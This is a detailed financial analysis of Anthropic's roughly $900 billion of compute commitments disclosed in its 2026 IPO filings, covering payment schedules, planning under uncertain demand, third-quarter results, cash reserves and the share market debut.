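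When Anthropic signed its six-year contract with Nscale in August 2026, it had to judge whether it would still want Nscale's chips in the early 2030s. Some of the TPU capacity described in the October filing won't arrive until 2031.

If Anthropic waits for better information, someone else may take the capacity. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and competes for them with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies". Anthropic can't count on finding capacity quickly whenever it runs short. It got SpaceX's Memphis site within a month of announcing the deal, but that was a finished data center whose owner was willing to rent it out.

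### When growth arrives a year late

Carmakers and airlines also order equipment before they know demand. The problem is harder for AI companies because their revenue grows so fast that a small error in timing is very expensive.

Suppose a company signs contracts to spend half of next year's expected revenue on compute, roughly the share Anthropic spent in the second quarter of 2026. Sales then stay flat for a year before growth resumes. The table shows what happens during that year, depending on how fast the company had expected to grow.

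| Growth the company expected | Actual revenue as a share of the forecast | Compute bill as a share of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 77% | 65% |
| 2 times | 50% | 100% |
| 3 times | 33% | 150% |
| 10 times | 10% | 500% |

The last column is the planned share (one half) multiplied by the expected growth. A company that expected 30% growth would have a bad year, but one that expected to triple would owe $1.50 for compute for every dollar it took in, before paying any staff. This would happen even if its sales reached the forecast level just twelve months late.

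Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold a year, on average, between 2023 and 2025. If it had ordered compute expecting that growth to continue, one year of flat revenue could have bankrupted it unless it had a lot of cash or very patient investors.

### Nine combinations of order and outcome

A company can also get its growth rate wrong. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue is ordering compute for two years from now. By then, customers might want $20 billion, $40 billion or $80 billion worth of its products. Each dollar of compute lets it earn up to $2 of revenue, close to Anthropic's ratio of 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company must pay for all the compute it orders, plus $5 billion of other fixed costs.

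It would need $10 billion, $20 billion or $40 billion of compute to meet these three levels of demand. The table shows its profit or loss for the year.

| Compute ordered | Demand is $20 billion | Demand is $40 billion | Demand is $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit |
| $20 billion | $5 billion loss | $15 billion profit | $15 billion profit |
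| $40 billion | $25 billion loss | $5 billion loss | $35 billion profit |

With the smallest order, the company makes money in every case, but if demand is high it turns away $60 billion of business that its rivals could take. The largest order can lead to either the highest profit or the only loss bigger than the company's current revenue.

If the chances of low, medium and high demand are 10%, 60% and 30%, the middle order earns $13 billion on average, and the smallest and largest each earn $5 billion.

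### Planning near the 10th percentile

Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand disappoints. Revenue has a 90% chance of being higher than in a 10th-percentile scenario, and a company that can pay its bills in that scenario can also pay them if revenue is higher.

In the example, that means placing the smallest order and accepting $8 billion less profit on average to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a loss.

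This is much more cautious than a company would be if it only wanted the highest average profit. Economists call the general question the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller earns the most on average by ordering up to this percentile of demand:

cost of being one unit short ÷ (cost of being one unit short + cost of having one unit too many)

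In the example, each missing dollar of compute costs the company $1 of profit ($2 of revenue minus $1 of compute), and each unused dollar also costs it $1. The company should therefore buy enough compute to meet the 50th percentile of forecast demand, since 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The 10th percentile would be right only if an unused dollar cost the company nine times as much as a missing one. That can happen if unused compute leads to bankruptcy, because the company then also loses all its later profits. If shortages make customers leave permanently, the right percentile is higher.

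Even the 10th percentile leaves some risk. A company that took a one-in-ten chance of falling short every year for five years would have a 41% chance of falling short at least once, if the years were independent. It might survive that, depending on how bad the year was and how much cash it had.

Cash lets a company order more without breaking the rule. With $10 billion in the bank, the company in the example could place the middle order, but not the largest, and still pay its bills if demand turned out low.

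Flexible contracts also help. Suppose the company orders $10 billion of compute and can rent more when needed at a 50% higher price. It makes $5 billion if demand is low, $10 billion if it is moderate and $20 billion if it is high. That averages $12.5 billion, almost as much as the middle order, with no chance of a loss. Anthropic's SpaceX contracts, which it will soon be able to leave at short notice, offer similar flexibility.

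Anthropic can also move chips between research and serving customers. If demand is higher than expected, it can take chips from research, though this slows progress on new models. If demand is lower, researchers can use the spare capacity, but this brings in no money to pay for the chips.

### Does the rule fit contracts that grew this fast?

A company following Amodei's rule would be short of compute most of the time, because demand would exceed its plans in nine out of ten scenarios. Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026, which suggests it had been cautious, although it could also have tried to buy more and failed.

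Anthropic's leases that had not yet begun grew 6.4-fold in the first half of 2026. Its revenue grew almost as fast, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 5.7 times what it had been in the last quarter of 2025. So the leases may have grown because Anthropic raised its low-growth forecast as its sales rose.

The weakness in this defense is that a great quarter is better evidence about the next quarter than about 2030. Growth soon slowed. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. That is still extremely fast, but a company that had expected the second quarter's growth rate to continue would have greatly overestimated its third-quarter revenue.

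Anthropic can also avoid some of the payments. Of the $895.4 billion of commitments in the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining amount, about $682 billion or 76%, is harder to avoid. If the company had planned mainly for low growth and added flexible contracts for the better scenarios, one might expect a larger flexible share.

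The payments run until 2045, so the problem is less urgent than the total makes it look. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the slightly larger November total before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $67 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can cover some of the difference with the $131 billion it had on hand, but it must also pay staff and other costs. Its "low-growth" scenario must therefore include substantial growth, unless the company expects to raise more money or cancel some of the contracts.

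Anthropic has relied on investors before. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, much more than the company's revenue that year. So when Amodei talked about the company's ability to meet its obligations, he can't have meant from revenue alone. But investors are least willing to provide money in the kind of year the rule is supposed to guard against.

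Anthropic may well still follow the rule, but the rule is less restrictive than "10th percentile" suggests, because it allows very large commitments if the company is confident enough about growth. Outsiders cannot check whether that confidence is reasonable without seeing the forecast, and a company with only three or four years of sales has very little history from which to estimate its worst one-in-ten outcome. Amodei also described the rule before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, so the company may have since become less cautious.

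### AI that helps develop its successors

Anthropic also spends so much because AI can increasingly do AI research. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Its models write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next models, which are then better at the same work.

A company that did this well could build up a large lead. Suppose two companies each need 12 months to develop a new generation of models, but one company's models cut its development time by a quarter with each generation. That company's first four generations would take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, or 33 months in all. The other company, still taking 12 months per generation, would need 48 months and finish 15 months later. If each generation cut the time by only 10%, the lead would be about seven months.

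This kind of research needs compute both to run the models that do the work and to run the experiments they design. If half of the original 12 months was spent waiting for experiments to finish, development would still take six months even if programming took no time. To shorten it further, the company would need more chips so that it could run more experiments at once. Automating research would therefore probably increase Anthropic's demand for compute, at least at first, although its models might also find ways to do the experiments with less compute.

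The size and duration of such a lead are uncertain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Rivals can also hire a company's staff and copy methods that become public, and they are automating their own research.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is some evidence against the idea that a company must stay ahead or lose. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because some of its models appealed less to customers. Its revenue still grew 45%. But one bad quarter is a weak test of the idea, because a rival 15 months ahead would be much more dangerous.

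Automated research also makes demand harder to forecast. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development "until after it has occurred". If the company can't tell how fast its models are improving, it will also struggle to predict how much customers will pay for them in 2029.

Anthropic's two reasons are in tension. Under Amodei's rule, more uncertainty means a smaller order. In the example, if 10th-percentile demand fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, the safe order would fall from $10 billion of compute to $5 billion. But if having too little compute means losing the race, a small order is not safe either. Anthropic would have to decide whether it was more likely to go bankrupt by ordering too much or become irrelevant by ordering too little.

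### Does competition justify the spending?

Competition explains why Anthropic spends so much, but competing companies can each have good reason to spend more even when doing so leaves them all worse off.

Suppose two companies share a market that brings in $300 billion a year before compute costs. Each can spend $50 billion or $100 billion on compute. If they spend the same, they split the market equally. If one spends twice as much as the other, its models are better and it gets 80% of the market. The table gives one company's profit.

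| | Rival spends $50 billion | Rival spends $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $50 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Company spends $100 billion | $140 billion | $50 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $40 billion more by spending $100 billion. The rival is in the same position, so both spend $100 billion and make $50 billion each. They would have made $100 billion each if both had spent less.

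The result changes if more compute makes the whole market bigger. If both companies double their spending and the market grows from $300 billion to more than $400 billion, both are better off. The spending therefore makes sense for shareholders if better models create enough new business, but not if they mostly move customers from one company to another.

So far they have clearly created new business. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026, far too much to have come only from rivals' customers. The years ahead are harder to judge. Garfinkle, who calls the listing "a trillion-dollar leap of faith", argues that AI could become commoditized over time. Customers would then see the models as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Prices would fall towards the cost of running the models, leaving little to pay for research.

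Even if the market grows, the spending could be bad for everyone else. So8res (2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that AI company leaders admit there is a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. So8res says their excuse is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. So8res doesn't claim to know whether that makes it right to build such machines, and asks whether it matters that the people doing it stand to make billions of dollars. But So8res argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

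That is a fair demand to make of a company that says competition forces it to spend. In the two-company example, neither company gains by cutting its budget alone, but both gain from an agreement to spend less. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow development of the most advanced AI on its own and that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry, which is consistent with the company's argument about competition. Its efforts to reach such an agreement would be better evidence of its sincerity than anything it tells investors about its rivals.

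## November 2026: the $900 billion total and the third-quarter loss

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in its October filing and disclosed it on 2 November 2026, in the first amendment to its S-1. It had promised to pay $895.4 billion under purchase agreements and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. The second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion.

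The first amendment also added results for July to September. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. One reason was that it had bought $5 billion of computing under short, expensive contracts to meet immediate needs, in addition to making large commitments for later years.

### The payment schedule

The total covers contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September and leases that have not started, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The table's amounts for the second and third periods were calculated by subtraction.

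| Period | Amendment of 2 November | Amendment of 10 November | Yearly average, 10 November figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion | |

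Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, a rate of about $39 billion a year. The payments due in the first year are almost 80% higher than that annual rate, and the average for the following three years is about three times the rate.

The averages don't show how steeply the payments climb before 2030. If the payments rose by the same amount every year from $70.7 billion, they would be $92 billion in the second year, $114 billion in the third and $136 billion in the fourth, and by the last months of 2030 Anthropic would be paying at a rate of $157 billion a year. The actual increases will probably be less even, because a large lease adds its full rent soon after the chips or the building becomes available.

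The $30 billion average for the later years is almost certainly too low for the early 2030s and too high for the 2040s. The three big cloud contracts all end by 2036, and the Broadcom chip leases end sooner. By 2040 Anthropic should be paying mostly for buildings and power. If those cost $8 billion a year, the equivalent of $160 billion of leases spread over 20 years, spending would total $72 billion from 2037 to 2045 and average about $63 billion a year from 2031 to 2036.

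EconoTimes does not explain what added $5.5 billion between the two amendments. Of that increase, $4.1 billion falls before the end of 2030. Most of the rent on a 20-year building lease would fall after that date, so the addition was more likely a contract for chips or cloud computing, or several small ones.

### Why the total exceeds the earlier tallies

The $895.4 billion total of 2 November is about $95 billion more than the "roughly $800b" that Mowshowitz counted in October, but the difference is probably much larger when both figures cover the same commitments. The October list that best matches Mowshowitz's figure includes $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, as does the $567 billion that Forlini reported. Anthropic's total leaves that capacity out because the contracts set no fixed amount. Without it, the October list comes to about $656 billion, roughly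 $240 billion less than Anthropic's total.

The next table starts from the draft that leaked in September. It separates new commitments from increases that come from counting more broadly, as far as the published figures allow.

| What the total includes | Amount | Running total | New promise or wider counting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | $518.2 billion | $518.2 billion | Starting point |
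| Larger amounts for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | $59.7 billion | $577.9 billion | New promises |
| Nscale and Lambda | About $85.1 billion | About $663 billion | Unclear |
| Leases signed by 30 June, other than Broadcom's | About $160.2 billion | About $823 billion | Wider counting |
| Contracts that nobody has identified | About $72.2 billion | $895.4 billion | Unclear |
| Increase in the amendment of 10 November | $5.5 billion | $900.9 billion | Probably new promises |

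About $65 billion of the $383 billion increase, or 17%, therefore comes from new or larger contracts. Another 42% comes from leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that nobody outside the company was counting at the time. The other 41% could belong to either group. For example, Nscale's contract dates from August, but the draft may have been written before then.

The lease row assumes that the leases Anthropic reported at the end of June include Broadcom's. If they don't, wider counting explains even more of the increase. The payment schedule supports the idea that building leases make up much of the difference, because the payments run to 2045 and no cloud contract with a known end date runs past 2036.

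Some of the unidentified $72 billion may be contracts already known from other sources. Nscale's second deal, Akamai's contract and the gas generators would together account for $60 billion of it, if Anthropic signed the Nscale deal in time and counted all three.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) notes that the draft covered six partners over roughly a decade, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic's commitments grew by 74% in the six weeks between the leak and the second amendment.

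The $900.9 billion total excludes contracts without a fixed price, which Radar Digital reports could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, when it arrives and on what terms. Both ends of that range are $25 billion higher than the October estimate for later TPU capacity, so Anthropic may have included another open-ended deal of about that size. If all the capacity arrived and Anthropic kept every contract, it would pay between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion in total.

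### The conditional $213.8 billion

EconoTimes and Radar Digital both put the agreements that are conditional or can be terminated at $213.8 billion, which leaves $681.6 billion without such terms. The published accounts of the second amendment do not update this breakdown.

If sales were poor, Anthropic could use a right to terminate to cut its costs. The conditions in other contracts include whether suppliers can borrow money, find sites and get regulatory approval. If a supplier couldn't borrow, Anthropic might be released from a contract when it badly wanted the chips. Once the conditions are met, the commitment becomes firm, even if Anthropic's sales have fallen. Neither report breaks down the $213.8 billion between contracts Anthropic can terminate and those that depend on conditions.

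This flexibility does little to reduce what Anthropic owes in the first year. These agreements account for only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due that year, so Anthropic would have to pay about $65.5 billion even if all of them fell through.

The $4.3 billion is also too small for the $213.8 billion to be the SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda contracts, although those add up to a similar $205.6 billion. SpaceX's bill alone should be about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or at least $31 billion in the first year. Even if Anthropic counted only the months after it could end the contract, the bill for July to September 2027 would be more than $9 billion.

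Anthropic may have counted only the cancellation rights it could already use. Its right to leave the SpaceX contracts does not begin until early 2027, so it may have treated them as firm. In that case, it could still avoid about $95 billion of the $681.6 billion, and the firm amount would be closer to $586 billion. Alternatively, the total may include the SpaceX contracts only for the months when Anthropic can't leave. The unidentified contracts would then come to about $168 billion instead of $72 billion.

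Even the firm payments depend on delivery because, as Sean points out, the three big cloud companies earn their minimums only as they build capacity and hand it over. If a supplier delivers late, Anthropic will have to wait for its chips, and the supplier will generally have to wait for its payment.

### Third-quarter results

Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second quarter and about twelve times as much as a year earlier. This was slightly more than the $16.8 billion that Bloomberg had reported before the amendment. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen 52%.

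Anthropic attributed the operating loss "primarily" to the $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for its donation matching program. The charge was non-cash, meaning it reduced reported profit without using any cash.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | +$5.40 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion | +$4.30 billion |
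| Donation matching | None reported | $2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| All other operating costs | $5.02 billion | $5.66 billion | +$0.64 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss | −$1.54 billion |

Revenue grew by $1.1 billion more than compute spending did, so the increase in compute spending did not eliminate the profit by itself. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.4% of revenue, the same percentage as in the second quarter. Headlines that blamed the loss on short-term compute therefore left out the donation charge, which was arguably the more important cause.

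Even so, compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic kept its profit margin only because its other costs grew slowly.

Two other results from the same quarter are less useful for understanding the computing bill. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, as in the first half of the year. Anthropic also reported an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.46 billion, which leaves out some costs and is $3.03 billion higher than the official operating result. The donation charge probably accounts for $2 billion of that difference, and pay in shares may account for much of the rest.

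### Why short-term compute costs so much

Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. It did not say how much more, but Cape Fear Advisors collected prices from other companies' disclosures and an HSBC estimate.

| How long the customer must pay | Example | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
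| An initial period, then 90 days' notice | SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, as HSBC estimates them | $22 million to $50 million |
| Three years | Recent contracts of IREN, a data center operator | Over $20 million |
| Five years | Contracts involving IREN, Nscale, Microsoft and Nvidia | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Contract length affects the price, but it does not explain all of the variation, because the contracts cover different chips and services. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, puts the cost of building AI infrastructure at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million per megawatt. An owner with a five-year customer can recover that by charging $10 million per megawatt a year, plus running costs and profit, while an owner whose customer might leave in six months has to allow for the chips standing idle or renting for much less afterwards. Owners can also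 charge more when chips are scarce.

If Anthropic paid $40 million per megawatt, its $5 billion bought about 500 megawatts for three months. The same capacity would have cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion at the five-year prices, which would have turned the operating loss into a profit of $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion. The smallest gap in the table is between HSBC's low estimate of $22 million and the most expensive five-year contract at $18.7 million. Even that difference would have saved about $750 million, enough for a small profit.

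These prices also help explain why Anthropic signs long contracts despite the risk. At $16 million a year, roughly what Nscale and Lambda charge, a megawatt costs $80 million over five years, whether or not the customer needs it. Short-term rental at $40 million a year costs as much after two years. A company confident it will need the capacity for more than two years saves money by committing, as long as short-term prices stay high.

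### Why Anthropic bought it, and whether it will recur

Anthropic probably had no cheaper way to get the capacity in time. EconoTimes reports that the company usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months in advance. To have long-term capacity ready for the third quarter of 2026, it would have needed to order it between January and September 2025. It would have had to foresee sales of $17 billion when its quarterly revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. The big contracts it signed in the spring of 2026 came too late to help, because much of their capacity does not start until 2027.

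The five-year prices are not quite a fair comparison, because Anthropic's alternative to buying expensive compute that quarter was mostly to have less of it, which would have meant slower service for customers or less research. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, and without the expensive compute Anthropic might have had to turn some of that business away.

Most of the $5 billion may have gone to SpaceX. The May contract cost $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion for the quarter, and Anthropic was signing further SpaceX deals at around the same time. The 90-day exit terms make "short-term commitments" a reasonable description. Total compute spending rose by only $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, so unless spending on long contracts fell, Anthropic must already have bought at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter. That is consistent with the SpaceX contract,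 which began in May at a reduced fee. However, the published accounts do not name the suppliers, and CoreWeave also sells short contracts.

If SpaceX is the main supplier, the expense will recur and probably grow. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2027, almost twice what it spent on all its short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can't leave all of the SpaceX agreements until about the end of June 2027.

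After that, Anthropic should have more choice, because Microsoft's contract started in November 2026 and the first new chips from Google, Broadcom and AMD should arrive during 2027. Anthropic could then drop the short-term capacity, or keep it if demand has outgrown its long-term orders again. Short-term prices may also fall by then if other buyers' new data centers open on schedule. The donation charge is harder to predict, but it doesn't affect how much cash Anthropic has for its computing bills.

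## Whether revenue can cover the payments

Anthropic owes its suppliers fixed sums for years, but most of its customers have committed to spending very little. In the first half of 2026, businesses that pay based on how much they use Claude brought in about $13.1 billion, roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Kahn reports that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also said that it expects its growth rate to fall.

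### What customers have promised

Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue (reported as "remaining performance obligations") at the end of June 2026. That was less than its second-quarter sales, and equal to 15% of the $70.7 billion it must pay suppliers in the twelve months from October.

Some of the $10.8 billion is cash Anthropic has already received, so it won't bring in new money for future bills. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), the measure combines deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid in advance, with non-cancelable amounts that Anthropic has not yet recorded as revenue.

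The measure also leaves out most of what customers will probably buy, because it excludes pay-by-use spending by businesses that have not signed a minimum. So far these customers have stayed and bought much more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But because they have not committed to a minimum, they can also cut their spending.

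Anthropic could survive the loss of any single customer. The top five brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Culled Criterion, and none accounted for more than 10%. A recession or a clearly better rival model would be more dangerous, because many customers might cut back at once. Cloud marketplaces handled 48% of first-half sales, so Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for customers as well as computing.

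Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto non-cancelable, multiyear contracts that set a minimum spend in exchange for a lower price per token (the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use). If a customer who spends $10 million a year agrees to a minimum of $7 million and gets a 20% discount, Anthropic's revenue falls to $8 million as long as use stays the same. If the customer later stops using Claude, Anthropic still gets $7 million a year. Giving up some revenue for this protection makes sense for a company with such large fixed bills, but the $10.8 billion committed so far is only a small start.

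### How much revenue the payments require

Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is a pace of about $68 billion a year. Payments from October 2027 to December 2030 will average about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to reach 1.7 times its third-quarter pace to cover them.

That would leave nothing for staff, sales or the cloud companies' share of each sale. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need about $244 billion of revenue a year, or 3.6 times the third-quarter pace. To keep the third quarter's lower ratio of $1.72, it would need about three times the third-quarter pace.

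These multiples are less alarming given the time Anthropic has to reach them. The middle of the period is May 2029, almost three years after the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow 22% a year to reach 1.7 times its current level by then, and 59% a year to reach 3.6 times. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a newer revenue figure from the amended filing, an annual pace of $81 billion after a large jump in a single month. Using this figure lowers the multiples to about 1.4 and 3. However, one month is a weaker basis than a quarter, and Ehsan notes that Anthropic warned of a possible sharp slowdown in the same filing.

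### Slow, middle and fast growth

Averages don't show whether revenue would arrive in time to cover the payments. The table below projects quarterly revenue from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2030 at three constant growth rates. It assumes that costs other than compute take a third of revenue, as they did in the third quarter excluding the donation charge, and that Anthropic signs no more computing contracts. Payments over the period total about $452 billion.

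| October 2026 to December 2030 | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth per year | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Revenue in the year to September 2030 | $113 billion | $231 billion | $376 billion |
| Money left for compute, whole period | $267 billion | $445 billion | $650 billion |
| Result after payments | $185 billion short | $6 billion short | $198 billion surplus |
| Result if prices are 20% lower | $238 billion short | $95 billion short | $68 billion surplus |
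| Result if half the conditional payments fall away | $135 billion short | $44 billion surplus | $248 billion surplus |
| Result if all the conditional payments fall away | $85 billion short | $94 billion surplus | $298 billion surplus |
| Result if prices are 20% lower and all the conditional payments fall away | $138 billion short | $5 billion surplus | $168 billion surplus |

Anthropic's revenue would need to grow about 41% a year for the company to break even over the period without drawing on its savings. Starting from the $81 billion pace, it would need to grow about 36% a year. Either rate would be remarkable for a company this size, but both are far below any growth rate Anthropic has reported so far.

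If payments rise steadily, the company would be about $10 billion short in the first year even with fast growth. With middle growth, it would be short by a total of about $33 billion over three years before revenue overtook the payments.

The price row assumes that a price cut wouldn't change how much customers use Claude. Lower prices usually increase use, and a 25% increase would bring revenue back to where it started. Anthropic would need more chips to handle the extra use, but at the first half's serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, this would add only about 4 cents per dollar. A price war would hurt Anthropic most if rivals also cut prices and no company gained customers.

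The conditional rows are rougher estimates because no published account gives a yearly schedule for the conditional $213.8 billion beyond the roughly $4 billion due in the first year. If the rest follows the same schedule as the other commitments, about $100 billion would be due before the end of 2030. Anthropic would also lose the capacity it stopped paying for, which would do little harm in the slow case but might make the fast case impossible.

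The most generous assumption is that Anthropic signs no new contracts. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it had signed for in October, and the open-ended TPU contracts alone could add $150 billion or more, some of it before 2031. At 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, serving customers would take about $56 billion of compute on $376 billion of revenue, out of the roughly $136 billion due that year. Whether the remaining compute would be enough for research depends on what competitors spend.

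### Counting the cash once

Anthropic had $131 billion before the share sale. That figure probably dates from the end of June, when the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Culled Criterion.

The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares sold under the underwriters' option, according to Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of nonvoting shares at the same price to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion from both sales after fees.

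The $117 billion already includes the $26 billion. Before the listing, Google had offered to invest another $20 billion and AMD had committed $5 billion. Their purchases of $10 billion and $2.5 billion counted toward those amounts, so the combined $12.5 billion was not additional money, though Anthropic received it earlier and without having to meet the conditions.

| Source | Amount | Availability |
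|---|---|---|
| Cash before the listing | About $131 billion | Now, apart from any part held as security for Broadcom |
| Share sales, after fees | About $117 billion | Now |
| Rest of Google's offer | $10 billion | If Anthropic meets the conditions |
| Rest of AMD's commitment | $2.5 billion | As chips arrive and go into use |
| Amazon's offer | Up to $15 billion | As computing capacity comes into use |
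| Broadcom notes | Up to $42 billion | Postpones rent, with interest |

The first two rows come to about $248 billion, though the company's cash will have changed somewhat since June. That would cover the slow case's $185 billion shortfall with $63 billion left over, or $10 billion if prices were also 20% lower. If revenue stayed flat at the third-quarter pace, the shortfall would reach about $259 billion by the end of 2030, and Anthropic would run out of money a few months before then.

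So the company could survive several years of disappointing growth. If 15% is close to the low-growth scenario that Amodei says it plans around, the contracts signed by November are consistent with his rule, but only because Anthropic raised so much from investors. It signed most of those contracts before it had the IPO money.

The payments look easier to cover after 2030. In the slow case, Anthropic would have about $82 billion a year left for compute by the end of 2030, and payments may average $63 billion a year from 2031 to 2036. But the chips installed in 2027 would be old by then, and Anthropic would have to sign new contracts to replace them if it wanted to keep competing.

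### Leaving contracts and reselling capacity

Exit rights could help more than the table shows. Leaving the SpaceX contracts early would save roughly $95 billion before 2030, if the $900.9 billion total includes that money. If Anthropic also owed none of the conditional payments, it would roughly break even in the slow case without using any savings. But it can't count on suppliers missing their conditions when it wants to save money.

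Anthropic might also rent spare capacity to other companies. AIStockWire notes that data center tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing, and that $451.2 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total is for leases that had not yet started on 30 September. SpaceX did something similar when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It is not clear from published accounts whether Anthropic's leases allow this, or whether it could resell the cloud computing it must buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

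The price Anthropic could get for spare chips is the bigger uncertainty. In late 2026, capacity on short contracts rented for around $40 million a year per megawatt, while capacity through Anthropic Direct costs perhaps $12 million, so Anthropic could rent out spare chips at a profit at that price. But it would most likely have many spare chips only if demand for AI had disappointed generally, and then other companies would be trying to rent out theirs too. If it resold a quarter of its capacity at half of what it paid, it would recover about $56 billion by the end of 2030, less than a third of the shortfall in the slow case. It couldn't also save money by cancelling that capacity.

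### The market debut

Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. On 18 November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million at $70 to $78 proposed in its last amendment. The sale raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters' option and was the largest IPO on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's shares opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. US stocks rose at the open, but the main indexes ended the day at seven-month lows on worries about AI. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November and at one point fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price.

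The shares then recovered quickly. They closed above $100 for the first time on 30 November and traded at around $110 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) warned that insider sales and the end of the "lock-up" periods, during which existing holders can't sell, would soon test whether the price could hold.

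By 1 December at least a dozen analysts recommended buying Anthropic's stock, three were neutral and none recommended selling. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported that Needham, an investment bank that had no part in the offering, set a price target of $150 on the first day, and that the average target across five buy ratings was about $116. At the end of November, Wedbush was reported to have rated the stock "outperform" with a $120 target (EconoTimes, *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target*, 2026).

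### Why the share price is weak evidence

Anthropic's share price doesn't show that the company can afford its commitments. A share can be worth a lot even if the company has a substantial chance of bankruptcy, because shareholders can lose only what they paid and can gain many times that. For example, a share with a 70% chance of being worth $150 and a 30% chance of being worth nothing, because the company can't pay its bills, is worth $105 today. That is close to the actual price in early December. But a 30% chance of failure would alarm a supplier expecting ten years of payments.

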